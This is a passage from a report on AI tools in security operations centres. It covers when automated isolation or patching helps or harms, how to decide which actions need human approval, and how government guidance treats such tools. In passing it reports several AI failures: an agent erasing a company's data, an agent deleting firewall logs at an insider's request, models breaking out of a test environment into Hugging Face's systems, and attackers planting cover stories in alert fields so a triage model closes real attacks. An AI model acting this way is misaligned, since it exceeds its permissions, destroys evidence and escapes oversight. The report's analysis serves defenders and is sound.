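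That number varies widely with the task. Bono's agent handles emails that an employee has already found suspicious, so the person most likely to click on a malicious link is on guard, though colleagues who received the same email may not be. The five common approaches tested on ALERT-BENCH missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts, though with a model from early 2025. It may be acceptable for a SOC to let the agent close reported emails without human review if the SOC regularly plants malicious ones and counts how many the agent dismisses. Before doing the same with alerts about its servers, a SOC would need to run the same kind of test on its own network.

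## Human approval of countermeasures that could break unusual systems

A tool can correctly identify an attack and still do harm by trying to stop it. The effect of a countermeasure depends on what the machine does for the organisation, and an alert contains almost no information about that. This rarely matters for an ordinary laptop, because isolating it interrupts one person's work, but on a bespoke system the countermeasure can do more damage than the attack.

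### How a correct verdict can lead to harm

In this invented example, a glass factory has a computer from 2008 that reads a furnace's temperature and sends new settings to the gas burners every 30 seconds. The company's asset inventory, its list of machines and their uses, still describes the computer as a spare workstation, which it was until an engineer started using it for the furnace. One night, an intruder on the office network gets into the computer through a flaw in its remote-access program and begins scanning other machines. An AI tool correctly identifies the attack and isolates the computer, cutting its connections to everything except the security software.

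Disconnecting the computer stops it from scanning other machines, but also stops it from sending burner settings. After a minute without instructions, a safety device shuts off the gas. Nobody in the SOC knows it does this. The furnace cools and the glass begins to harden. An analyst can reconnect the computer in seconds, but the engineers have to reheat the furnace slowly, and the factory loses several days of production.

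A patch could have had the same result. Installing it would require restarting the computer, which takes more than a minute. The patch would also replace a Windows component that the control program needs, and the company that wrote the program closed years ago.

Better evidence about the intruder would not have prevented any of this, because the tool lacked an accurate inventory entry, a record that the burners depended on the computer, and any information about the old software or how long a furnace takes to restart. A plant engineer would have known most of it, and could also have suggested blocking traffic from the office network, which would have cut off the intruder and left the burners connected.

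Gaps in an inventory make verdicts worse too. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the network of a large technology company and then removed the device inventory. One detection method produced 64% more false positives because it could no longer connect a person's device with their account.

Language models can also hallucinate response actions that don't work, as *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) warns. That paper frames the task as finding the sequence of actions that restores the system fastest. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) proposes trying the candidate actions on a digital twin, a working copy of the system, and choosing among them by the recovery costs measured there. A twin of the furnace computer would have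 exposed the problem only if its builders had included the burners and their safety device, so the method helps least where nobody has documented the dependencies.

### The McAfee and CrowdStrike failures

The two best-known failures of automatic security changes happened on ordinary computers. In one of them, on 21 April 2010, McAfee released an antivirus update that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus, as US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) reported. The software quarantined the file, and the computer began restarting repeatedly, according to a Microsoft alert (2010). The fault mainly affected Windows XP Service Pack 3. *McAfee Glitch 'Bricks' Windows XP PCs* (Leffall, 2010) put the damage at thousands of company workstations, and there seems to be no firmer public count.

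Many companies distributed McAfee's updates from a central program. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, noted that this program appeared to have spread the faulty update faster. The program could not send out the correction because the affected machines had lost their network connections.

CrowdStrike's failure was much larger. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices but enough to disrupt hospitals and airlines, TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported.

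CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the update's detection rules, which had 21 fields, and the program that read them, which supplied only 20 values. When a rule required the 21st value, the program read past the end of its list. The program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so its failure crashed Windows too.

The mismatch had existed since February. Earlier rules had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st field, so the program had never needed to check that field. The tests used the same wildcard. The software that checked each update before release was written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values, and CrowdStrike released the update without trying it on a small group of customers first. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online again.

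Neither failure came from an AI decision. McAfee's software acted on a mistaken virus description, and CrowdStrike made a programming error in content that it describes as separate from its AI detection. The two cases therefore aren't evidence of how often an AI tool would choose a bad mitigation, but they show how much damage one mistake can do when security software has deep access to many machines and changes them all at once. An AI tool with the same access would carry the same risk, even if its verdict were accurate.

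### Patches for flaws that AI found

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email service, the US Federal Aviation Administration, several large banks and an internal system at the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's office linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches. AI models had been finding software flaws faster than before, and organisations were rushing to fix them. Warner said that some had applied several updates at once, according to *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* (Singh).

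Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026). In the same article, the head of technology at one security company said that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without the full cycle of tests. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors patching flaws that a single AI model exposed.

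It is less certain that the rush caused the outages. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported that the Director of National Intelligence told Congress there was so far no indication that they were related. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. Even if Warner's office is right, as far as anyone has reported, people applied the patches, and AI had increased the number of decisions they had to make.

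The Microsoft outage has the fullest public explanation and is a good example of a fault in an unusual configuration. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a defect that was absent from standard Windows and specific to a setup used by Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The defect arrived with a fix in July and had no visible effect for more than three months. Microsoft's tests missed it because they used different traffic and less powerful hardware, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reported. Microsoft says AI agents did not cause the outage, according to Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*.

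There seems to be no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI security tool causing an outage through its own response or patch. This is only mildly reassuring, because few tools have had permission to make such changes for long, and a company that suffered an outage would have little reason to publicise it.

The closest cases involve AI agents doing other work. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* blamed an Amazon outage on Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Amazon replied that misconfigured access controls were the cause, but the software company Docker argues in a blog post that giving an agent that much access was itself a decision. IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) describes an agent that erased a company's data in seconds. The paper recommends using access controls to limit what each agent can do, because a written policy alone won't stop an agent.

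### When isolation is worth its cost

A simple rule can weigh the harm from a mitigation against the harm from an attack. Suppose isolating a system always costs O, mostly in interrupted work, and averts a loss A with probability p. The average gain from isolating is p × A − O, so a SOC should:

isolate when p × A > O, which is the same as p > O ÷ A

All the dollar figures below are invented. The plant controller stands for the furnace computer.

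| System | O | A | Threshold (O ÷ A) | Average gain from isolating at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $500 | $50,000 | 1% | $4,500 |
| Plant controller | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | 40% | −$300,000 |

At the same 10% probability, the SOC should isolate the laptop and leave the controller connected, even though an attack on the controller would cost 20 times as much.

The probability p is the chance that isolation averts the loss, which can be much lower than the chance that the alert is real. Even if the attack is certain, isolation might avert the loss only 30% of the time because the intruder has probably already spread to other machines. That is below the controller's threshold, so isolating the controller would be a mistake.

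A tool's confidence score is a poor substitute for p. Canale found that the scores from one detection method ranked alerts usefully but were not probabilities, and that every language model fine-tuned for triage gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. The measured share of past alerts that were real attacks is a better guide. At AIDA's estimated precision of 0.82% on NCSA's network, isolating a laptop would cost $500 and avert an average of $410 in losses, even if isolation always worked.

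The rule changes slightly for patches, because a patch only sometimes breaks anything. If a patch has a 10% chance of stopping the controller, its expected cost is $40,000, and the threshold falls to 4%. Of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%, according to The Straits Times. The chance that someone will use a particular flaw against one factory is usually lower, though some exploitation goes unnoticed. The factory should therefore test most patches before installing them on the controller, and hurry only for flaws that attackers are already using on similar systems.

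### When nobody knows the cost

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of O. The glass factory's inventory lists the furnace computer as a workstation, so a tool would use the laptop's figures. At p = 10%, it would calculate a gain of $4,500 and isolate the computer, although doing so would lose $300,000 on average.

A little doubt about the inventory changes the threshold a great deal. Suppose 1 in 20 of the factory's listed workstations actually controls equipment. The average O is then:

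0.95 × $500 + 0.05 × $400,000 = $20,475

The average A also rises, to $97,500, and the threshold for isolating a listed workstation goes from 1% to 21%. Because p = 10% is now below the threshold, the tool should no longer isolate any of these workstations without investigating further.

If the SOC knew which kind of machine each alert involved, it would isolate the 95% that are real workstations and gain an average of $4,275 per alert. When p is below 1% or above 40%, knowing would make no difference, because the right action is the same for both kinds. A tool should therefore ask about an unfamiliar system when p lies between the thresholds for its plausible uses.

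### What waiting for approval costs

An attacker may do damage while a request waits. Let w be the share of A that is lost in that time and c the cost of the approver's attention. If the approver always works out correctly whether isolation would help, asking first gains an average of:

p × [(1 − w) × A − O] − c

With c at $25, the results are:

| System | p | w | Isolate at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
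| Laptop | 10% | 20% | $4,500 | $3,925 |
| Plant controller | 10% | 20% | −$300,000 | $39,975 |
| Plant controller | 50% | 20% | $100,000 | $199,975 |
| Plant controller | 50% | 60% | $100,000 | −$25 |

Asking a person to approve isolating the laptop wastes money, because isolating it by mistake costs little. For the controller, human approval is well worth the delay unless the attack moves very fast.

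Approvers make mistakes, which can cancel the benefit of asking them. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial confirmed 88% of the agent's correct alarms but also 54% of its wrong ones. Judging an email is a different task, but with an approver of that quality, asking about the controller at p = 50% and w = 20% would gain only about $68,000, and isolating it at once would be better.

The calculation also allows only two choices: isolating the controller or leaving it alone. Suppose blocking traffic from the office network costs $2,000 and works 80% as often as full isolation. At p = 50%, the gain is $398,000, about twice the best result in the table. An approver who can suggest such an alternative is therefore worth far more than one who can only approve or reject isolation.

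### Which actions need approval

Nobody can run these calculations for every alert at night, so a SOC has to sort its actions in advance. Two properties matter most: how easily people can reverse the action, and how many systems and users it reaches. Alevizos and Dekker reserve high-risk actions for experts without defining high risk, and a table like this one would supply a definition:

| Action | Time to undo | Who decides |
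|---|---|---|
| Search stored logs | Nothing to undo | The tool |
| Log out one user, or isolate an ordinary laptop | Minutes | The tool, while a person watches and can reverse it |
| Isolate a server that others depend on | Minutes to reconnect, longer to recover lost work | An analyst and the server's owner |
| Patch thousands of machines | Depends on whether rollback works | A person, at each stage of the rollout |
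| Stop industrial equipment or delete data | Days, or never | The system's owner and the SOC together |
| Change a system that nobody has identified | Unknown | A person, until someone identifies it |

Isolation appears at several levels of this table, so a rule that lets a tool "isolate machines" covers both the laptop and the furnace. For this reason, IANS Research advises organisations to base approval requirements on an action's impact rather than the type of task.

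Ordinary software should enforce the table, because attackers can influence a language model. In Canale's simulation, an attacker could write cover stories into fields such as a program's file path, see the verdict and try again. Within eight attempts, the attacker got one model to close 56% of the attack cases that the model had not already closed on its own. Fixed limits on which alerts the model could close cut this to 30%. The experiment concerned dismissals, but an attacker might also try to trigger a mitigation. If suspicious traffic is enough to make a tool isolate the furnace computer, an attacker can stop the furnace by sending that traffic, without breaking into the computer.

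The security company Rapid7 also keeps some work manual in its own SOC, even for investigation. *Automated Threat Hunting* (McDermott, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads threat reports and writes searches for the techniques they mention. An analyst reviews every search before use, and software then runs the approved ones automatically on the company's stored logs. Searches with Velociraptor, a program that examines computers while they are running, remain manual because of the access they require and their potential impact.

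Log searches read copies of past records, so a badly written one mostly wastes computing time. A live search runs on the machine itself and could slow down or disturb an old system. Rapid7 publishes no error rates for either kind of search, so its practice is an example of careful design but does not show how much harm the manual step prevents.

A SOC can loosen these limits as evidence accumulates. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos advised reviewing an autonomous system's decisions closely for its first 90 to 180 days. The SOC could then allow an action with less oversight on the systems where it has worked, and keep it restricted everywhere else.

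### Staged rollout, rollback and time limits

A staged rollout applies a change to a few machines, waits, and continues only if they still work. CrowdStrike adopted this practice after its faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. New content now goes to a small trial group and then to successively larger groups of customers, who can choose when they receive it. The faulty update crashed a computer the next time Windows sent a certain kind of message, so a trial group would probably have revealed the problem quickly. If that group had held 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

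Staging works badly for rare systems. If a patch breaks one machine in 1,000, a random first ring of 100 machines has a 90% chance of containing none of them. Testing on a ring of ordinary laptops doesn't show whether a patch will break the furnace computer. A factory with only one such computer can't stage the change at all, so it has to test on a spare or wait for planned maintenance. Staging can also miss a delayed fault. Microsoft's July fix reached its systems over several weeks, but the defect stayed hidden until November.

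People need a way to reverse a faulty change that works even on a broken machine. McAfee's central program could not do this because it needed the network connection that the update had disabled. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a defect from months earlier, so its engineers had to write a new update, and the outage lasted almost 24 hours. Staff could usefully rehearse recovery on a spare machine with no network and no working security software, and time how long they take to restore it.

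Time-limited containment protects against mistakes that nobody notices. The tool might isolate a laptop for an hour, then reconnect it unless a person extends the isolation. An attacker could wait for the limit to expire, so the tool should run its searches again before reconnecting a system. The limit must also be shorter than the time the system can tolerate being isolated. An hour is reasonable for a laptop but too long for the furnace, whose burners go out after a minute of isolation.

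### What an approver needs

Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Such an approval adds delay and little else, and automation bias makes it likely that the person will agree. For the furnace computer, a better request would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Isolate the computer from every network |
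| Evidence | It scanned 240 machines in five minutes after a connection from the office network. Of 20 similar past alerts, 10 were attacks |
| Missing evidence | No record of which programs are running |
| What depends on it | Unknown. The inventory says "spare workstation", but it contacts two burner controllers every 30 seconds |
| Cost of waiting | The intruder has not yet reached another machine |
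| Narrower option | Block traffic from the office network only |
| How to undo it | Reconnect the computer. Nobody has tested this |
| Deadline | Ten minutes, then apply the narrower option and call the plant manager |

The entry about dependencies is the most valuable. Software can compile it from network records even when the inventory is wrong, and if the two conflict, the approver has reason to be careful. As with missing logs, writing "unknown" is safer than leaving the field empty.

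No single person is likely to be able to judge the whole request. An analyst can assess whether the attack is real and whether isolation would stop it, which gives p. The plant engineer knows what stopping the computer would do, which gives O. A senior manager may have the authority to accept a $400,000 loss but know neither p nor O. Serious actions should therefore require approval from both the analyst and the engineer, and the organisation should give them that authority in advance. This requires an engineer on call at night, when many attacks begin.

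The number of requests must also be small enough for approvers to consider each one properly. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that security teams don't always have time to test every update fully because there are so many. One reason to let tools handle laptops without approval is that it leaves engineers more attention for countermeasures that affect furnaces.

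The default for an unanswered request should depend on the system. The tool should isolate an ordinary laptop that is above its threshold. For the furnace computer, it should apply the narrower block and call the next person on the list. If all systems had the same default, an attacker could strike on a holiday and either cause damage by triggering isolation or meet no resistance because the requests lapsed.

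### Attacks that move faster than people

The main objection to approval is that it takes too long when intruders spread quickly. Software vendors are under the same time pressure. Business Today reports that Microsoft wants to deploy urgent security fixes safely worldwide within an hour, whereas an earlier fix took five to six days.

The objection is right for most machines, and the rule is consistent with it. Isolating a laptop causes little disruption, so the tool should do it without asking. The objection is weaker for bespoke systems, where a request with a ten-minute deadline fits well within CrowdStrike's average of 48 minutes. NCSA's delay was much longer because nobody had looked at the alerts, and a request that rings an engineer's phone would be more likely to get a quick answer.

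The tool can also take precautions while it waits. Bugal told PCQuest that some protective actions can start before an investigation ends, such as stopping a suspicious process from moving to other systems or preventing a user from opening new sessions. Bugal accepts that this may temporarily disrupt legitimate work. Sophos sells such services, but the reasoning holds wherever the precaution causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. The plant engineer could approve the block on office traffic months in advance, so the tool could apply it to the furnace computer in seconds.

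The remaining case is an attack too fast for any approval on a system with no safe partial measure. If more than half the damage would occur within ten minutes, isolating the controller at once and accepting the loss of production is the better choice on its figures. The owner should make that choice beforehand and write down the costs. Making isolation cheaper is a better solution. If engineers fitted the burners with a local control that kept the furnace hot for a day without the computer, O might fall from $400,000 to $5,000 and the threshold from 40% to 0.5%. The tool could then isolate the computer without waiting for approval.

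## What governments and standards bodies ask for

Governments have published much advice on documenting AI tools and reviewing their decisions, and nearly all of it is voluntary. The main binding text, the European Union's AI Act, probably does not apply to tools that triage security alerts.

### The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint advice on AI agents, according to NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). Two of the agencies are American. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, covers agents in any kind of work and is not binding.

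One risk it describes is a loss of accountability, because the cause of an agent's action can be hard to establish. In the agencies' example, several agents approve payments together. One plans, another retrieves information, and a third carries out the payment, but the result is wrong. Because each agent had a narrow task and the logs are scattered, nobody can tell which one caused the mistake. Running the case again may not help, because an agent can act differently on the same prompt.

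The agencies also warn that an agent with search tools may still rely on what its model learned in training, often with no sign of this in its output. The AI companion in the university SOC made a similar error when it named a suspicious web address that appeared in none of its sources.

Their remedy is for organisations to log prompts and the agent's tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, as well as the information it retrieves. The agent's responses should also identify the sources of their main points. Together these entries would cover most of what a case record needs about the tool's method.

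Agents should not be able to write to these logs, and any request to delete one should need a person's approval. The agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that installs patches. A malicious insider tells it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it.

The agencies concede that full logs are large and repetitive. For triage, finding anything in them is harder than storing them. AIDA processes about 37,000 tokens per alert, so NCSA's 13,764 daily alerts would produce around 509 million tokens a day, or roughly 2 gigabytes of text at four characters per token. The agencies suggest, among other things, having software flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. This is a sensible use of the recorded reasoning because it doesn't assume that the reasoning is faithful.

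The agencies say that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. They should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require approval for those where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to agree as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents is weak protection if they all use the same model.

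These criteria suit countermeasures better than dismissals. A wrongly dismissed intrusion can do as much damage as anything on the agencies' list. Closing an alert still looks safe to automate, because it deletes nothing and an analyst can reopen the alert at any time. An organisation that worked only from the agencies' examples could therefore let an agent close every alert unsupervised and believe it had followed the advice.

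### Whether security work is low-risk

The introduction to the guidance advises organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An agent in a SOC hardly fits that description, because it reads sensitive logs and its mistakes can leave an intruder in place. Taken literally, the advice rules out the agents that Elastic already runs in its own SOC.

The conclusion of the same document is looser. There the agencies recommend deploying agents gradually, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", but do not repeat the earlier limit on what agents may do.

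The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, has since leaned towards the second. Its May 2026 guide, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, encourages the use of AI in SOCs and mentions automated triage as a way to cope with a surge of incidents. On 24 July, ASD (2026) issued a statement about a test in which OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards for the test. ASD concluded from the incident that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, and that organisations should begin with "lower-risk" uses and expand from there. It also urged them to read the Five Eyes guidance.

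"Lower-risk" is easier to satisfy than "low-risk", because a SOC can always find a task that is less dangerous than another. An agent that can only read logs and recommend a verdict is lower-risk than one that can close alerts, which is lower-risk than one that can isolate servers. All three handle sensitive data, so the texts are compatible only if "low-risk and non-sensitive" describes where to start, and the agencies have not said that it does.

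Under the May guide, people should approve "high impact or state-changing actions", and a tool may act alone only if the action is narrow, reversible and approved in advance. Isolating a laptop seems to fall under both rules, since it changes the machine's state but is easy to undo. The rules are consistent if approval in advance satisfies the first one, as when a plant engineer approves a block on office traffic months ahead.

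The guide also includes an invented example of triage, in which a SOC's platform combines data from several sources, ranks incidents for analysts to review and suppresses false positives. Over time the organisation gains confidence in the platform. But nobody in the example checks the suppressed alerts, so confidence would grow in much the same way even if some of them were attacks. Elsewhere the guide does recommend testing a tool on the organisation's own network, with noisy and incomplete data, because vendors' claims and demonstrations are not enough.

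The most useful part for a SOC may be the appendices, which list questions to put to vendors. Several concern the matters that tool documentation should cover:

- What does the tool assume about the quality of the data, the design of the systems and the behaviour of attackers?
- How does it communicate uncertainty or incomplete information?
- What does it do when a data source is unavailable?
- How does the vendor prevent automation bias among analysts?

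A vendor could answer all of these once, before the sale, and the tool might still never mention a missing log in its verdicts.

### AI near industrial equipment

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the one that ran the furnace. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The advice mostly concerns AI that helps run a plant, but its examples include autonomous defence of both office and industrial systems.

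This is the strictest of the voluntary texts on human control. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, and that operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They recommend sending data out of the industrial network for analysis, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A triage tool set up this way could examine the furnace computer's records but could not use that link to change anything on it. Operators also need a way to bypass the AI and return to ordinary automation or manual control.

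The agencies acknowledge that outdated and bespoke systems make it hard to collect good data, and that the plant's operators have to supply the missing knowledge. They recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. They consider it an open question whether current explanation methods are adequate for industrial use.

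Governments and standards bodies also want operators to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. Axelsson made the same argument in 2000. A vendor that reported only "99% accuracy" would not give operators this information.

The document states that everything in it is voluntary. Several companies that sell security products, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it.

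### NIST's frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a voluntary list of outcomes for any organisation that builds or uses AI, whatever the purpose. Under the framework, organisations should document a system's "knowledge limits", how people will oversee its output, the results of evaluating the system for bias, and any risks they cannot measure. They should also define who is responsible for oversight.

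The framework therefore touches on method, bias and gaps, but only for the system as a whole, so an organisation could satisfy it with one good description of its triage tool. NIST was revising the framework in December 2025, according to a footnote in its draft profile for AI and cyber security.

The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), goes through the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and adds advice on securing AI, defending with AI and resisting attacks that use AI. One of its examples of defending with AI is sorting large volumes of alerts.

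In the part on governance, Megas and colleagues recommend that users learn how an AI system makes decisions and how to recognise and respond to its mistakes. For AI used in defence, they recommend human checks and "confidence thresholds" that indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on. These thresholds depend on accurate confidence scores, so they would be useless with Canale's fine-tuned models, which assigned the same confidence to every answer.

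The profile is still a preliminary draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May. In mid-November the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The profile is voluntary, but Mondaq's legal analysis, *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use it as a benchmark for reasonable security.

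In August 2026 NIST also released a draft guide to using AI to assess an organisation against the Cybersecurity Framework. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* reports that in one of the guide's examples the AI documents its assumptions and records gaps in the evidence, and that qualified people should always review the output before the organisation relies on it. This is close to what a case record needs, but the guide covers periodic assessments rather than alerts.

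### The duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles cover human review and documentation.

Article 12 of the Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The Act lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a camera. Those logs must include the database searched and any input that led to a match, but the list does not include inputs that led to no match. A triage tool that logged on the same principle would record the alerts it escalated but not those it dismissed, and the dismissals most need checking.

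Article 13 covers information for the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also describe the input data the system needs and its performance for particular groups of people. A tendency to miss more attacks on Linux servers, or to fail when logs are missing, would count as a known circumstance that affects accuracy, not as a difference in performance between groups of people. This information belongs in the tool's documentation, and Article 13 does not require a note with each verdict.

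Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They don't have to approve each output, but with most remote biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the analysts in Bono's trial knew that the agent made mistakes and still tended to accept its dismissals.

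These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as certain machines, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the changes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

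### Whether a triage tool is high-risk

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its purpose is listed in Annex III. Alert triage is not listed. The nearest entry covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A triage tool at a power company might seem to qualify.

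Recital 55, part of the EU AI Act's introductory text, states that components meant to be used "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. Its examples of safety components are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

This probably settles the matter for an ordinary triage tool, but there is some room for argument. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and Article 3 defines a safety component partly by whether its failure would endanger people or property. A tool with permission to disconnect the controllers in an electricity substation could endanger both if it failed. Its vendor would reply that the purpose of disconnecting them is to stop an attack, and the recital supports that argument. The word "solely" matters too, because a tool that also monitored equipment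 for overheating would have a second purpose.

Annex III also includes AI that monitors and evaluates the behaviour of workers. A tool that rates employees by how likely they are to steal data fits this description much more closely than one that looks for stolen accounts. Annex III's exemption for minor and preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile individuals. An organisation that buys an employee-rating tool should get legal advice before assuming that Recital 55 protects it.

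Because of the exclusion, a security tool that could cut off a water system's pumps by mistake probably does not have to meet the duties on logging, information and oversight, even though a program that monitors the system's water pressure does.

### The documents compared

| Document | Binding? | Method | Biases | Data gaps | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance on agents, May 2026 | No | Log each step, tool and source | Monitor outputs for signs of bias | Stop and escalate when uncertain | Before high-impact actions |
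| ASD guide to AI in cyber defence, May 2026 | No | Log inputs, decisions and outputs | Ask vendors about error rates and assumptions | Ask vendors how the tool handles missing data | Before high-impact or state-changing actions |
| ASD statement, July 2026 | No | Log actions, decisions and tool use | No specific advice | No specific advice | Before high-impact or sensitive actions |
| OT guidance, December 2025 | No | Log inputs and outputs | Know the expected error rates | Use plant experts to improve the data | Before AI actively controls equipment |
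| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | No; under revision | Explain and document the model | Evaluate and document | Document the system's knowledge limits | Define how people oversee it |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile, December 2025 | No; preliminary draft | Tell users how the AI makes decisions | Tell users the known limitations | Use thresholds to flag unreliable output | Human checks on AI used in defence |
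| EU AI Act, Articles 12–14 | Yes, from December 2027, but probably not for triage | Log events automatically | State accuracy and what reduces it | Specify the input data needed | People must be able to override and stop it |

None of these documents requires a tool to record what data it lacked for each verdict. They better cover how the tool reached the verdict, since the Five Eyes agencies recommend logging every step of an agent's work. None requires a note of known biases with each verdict either, but that matters less because the tool's documentation can describe them.

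The standing description cannot replace a record of missing data. US intelligence agencies require their analysts to explain gaps in their knowledge, but no equivalent rule applies to triage tools. In the case of FS-07, the server whose program log was offline, a tool could follow the Five Eyes advice on logging by truthfully recording that it had searched the log and retrieved nothing, without recording that the log was unavailable.
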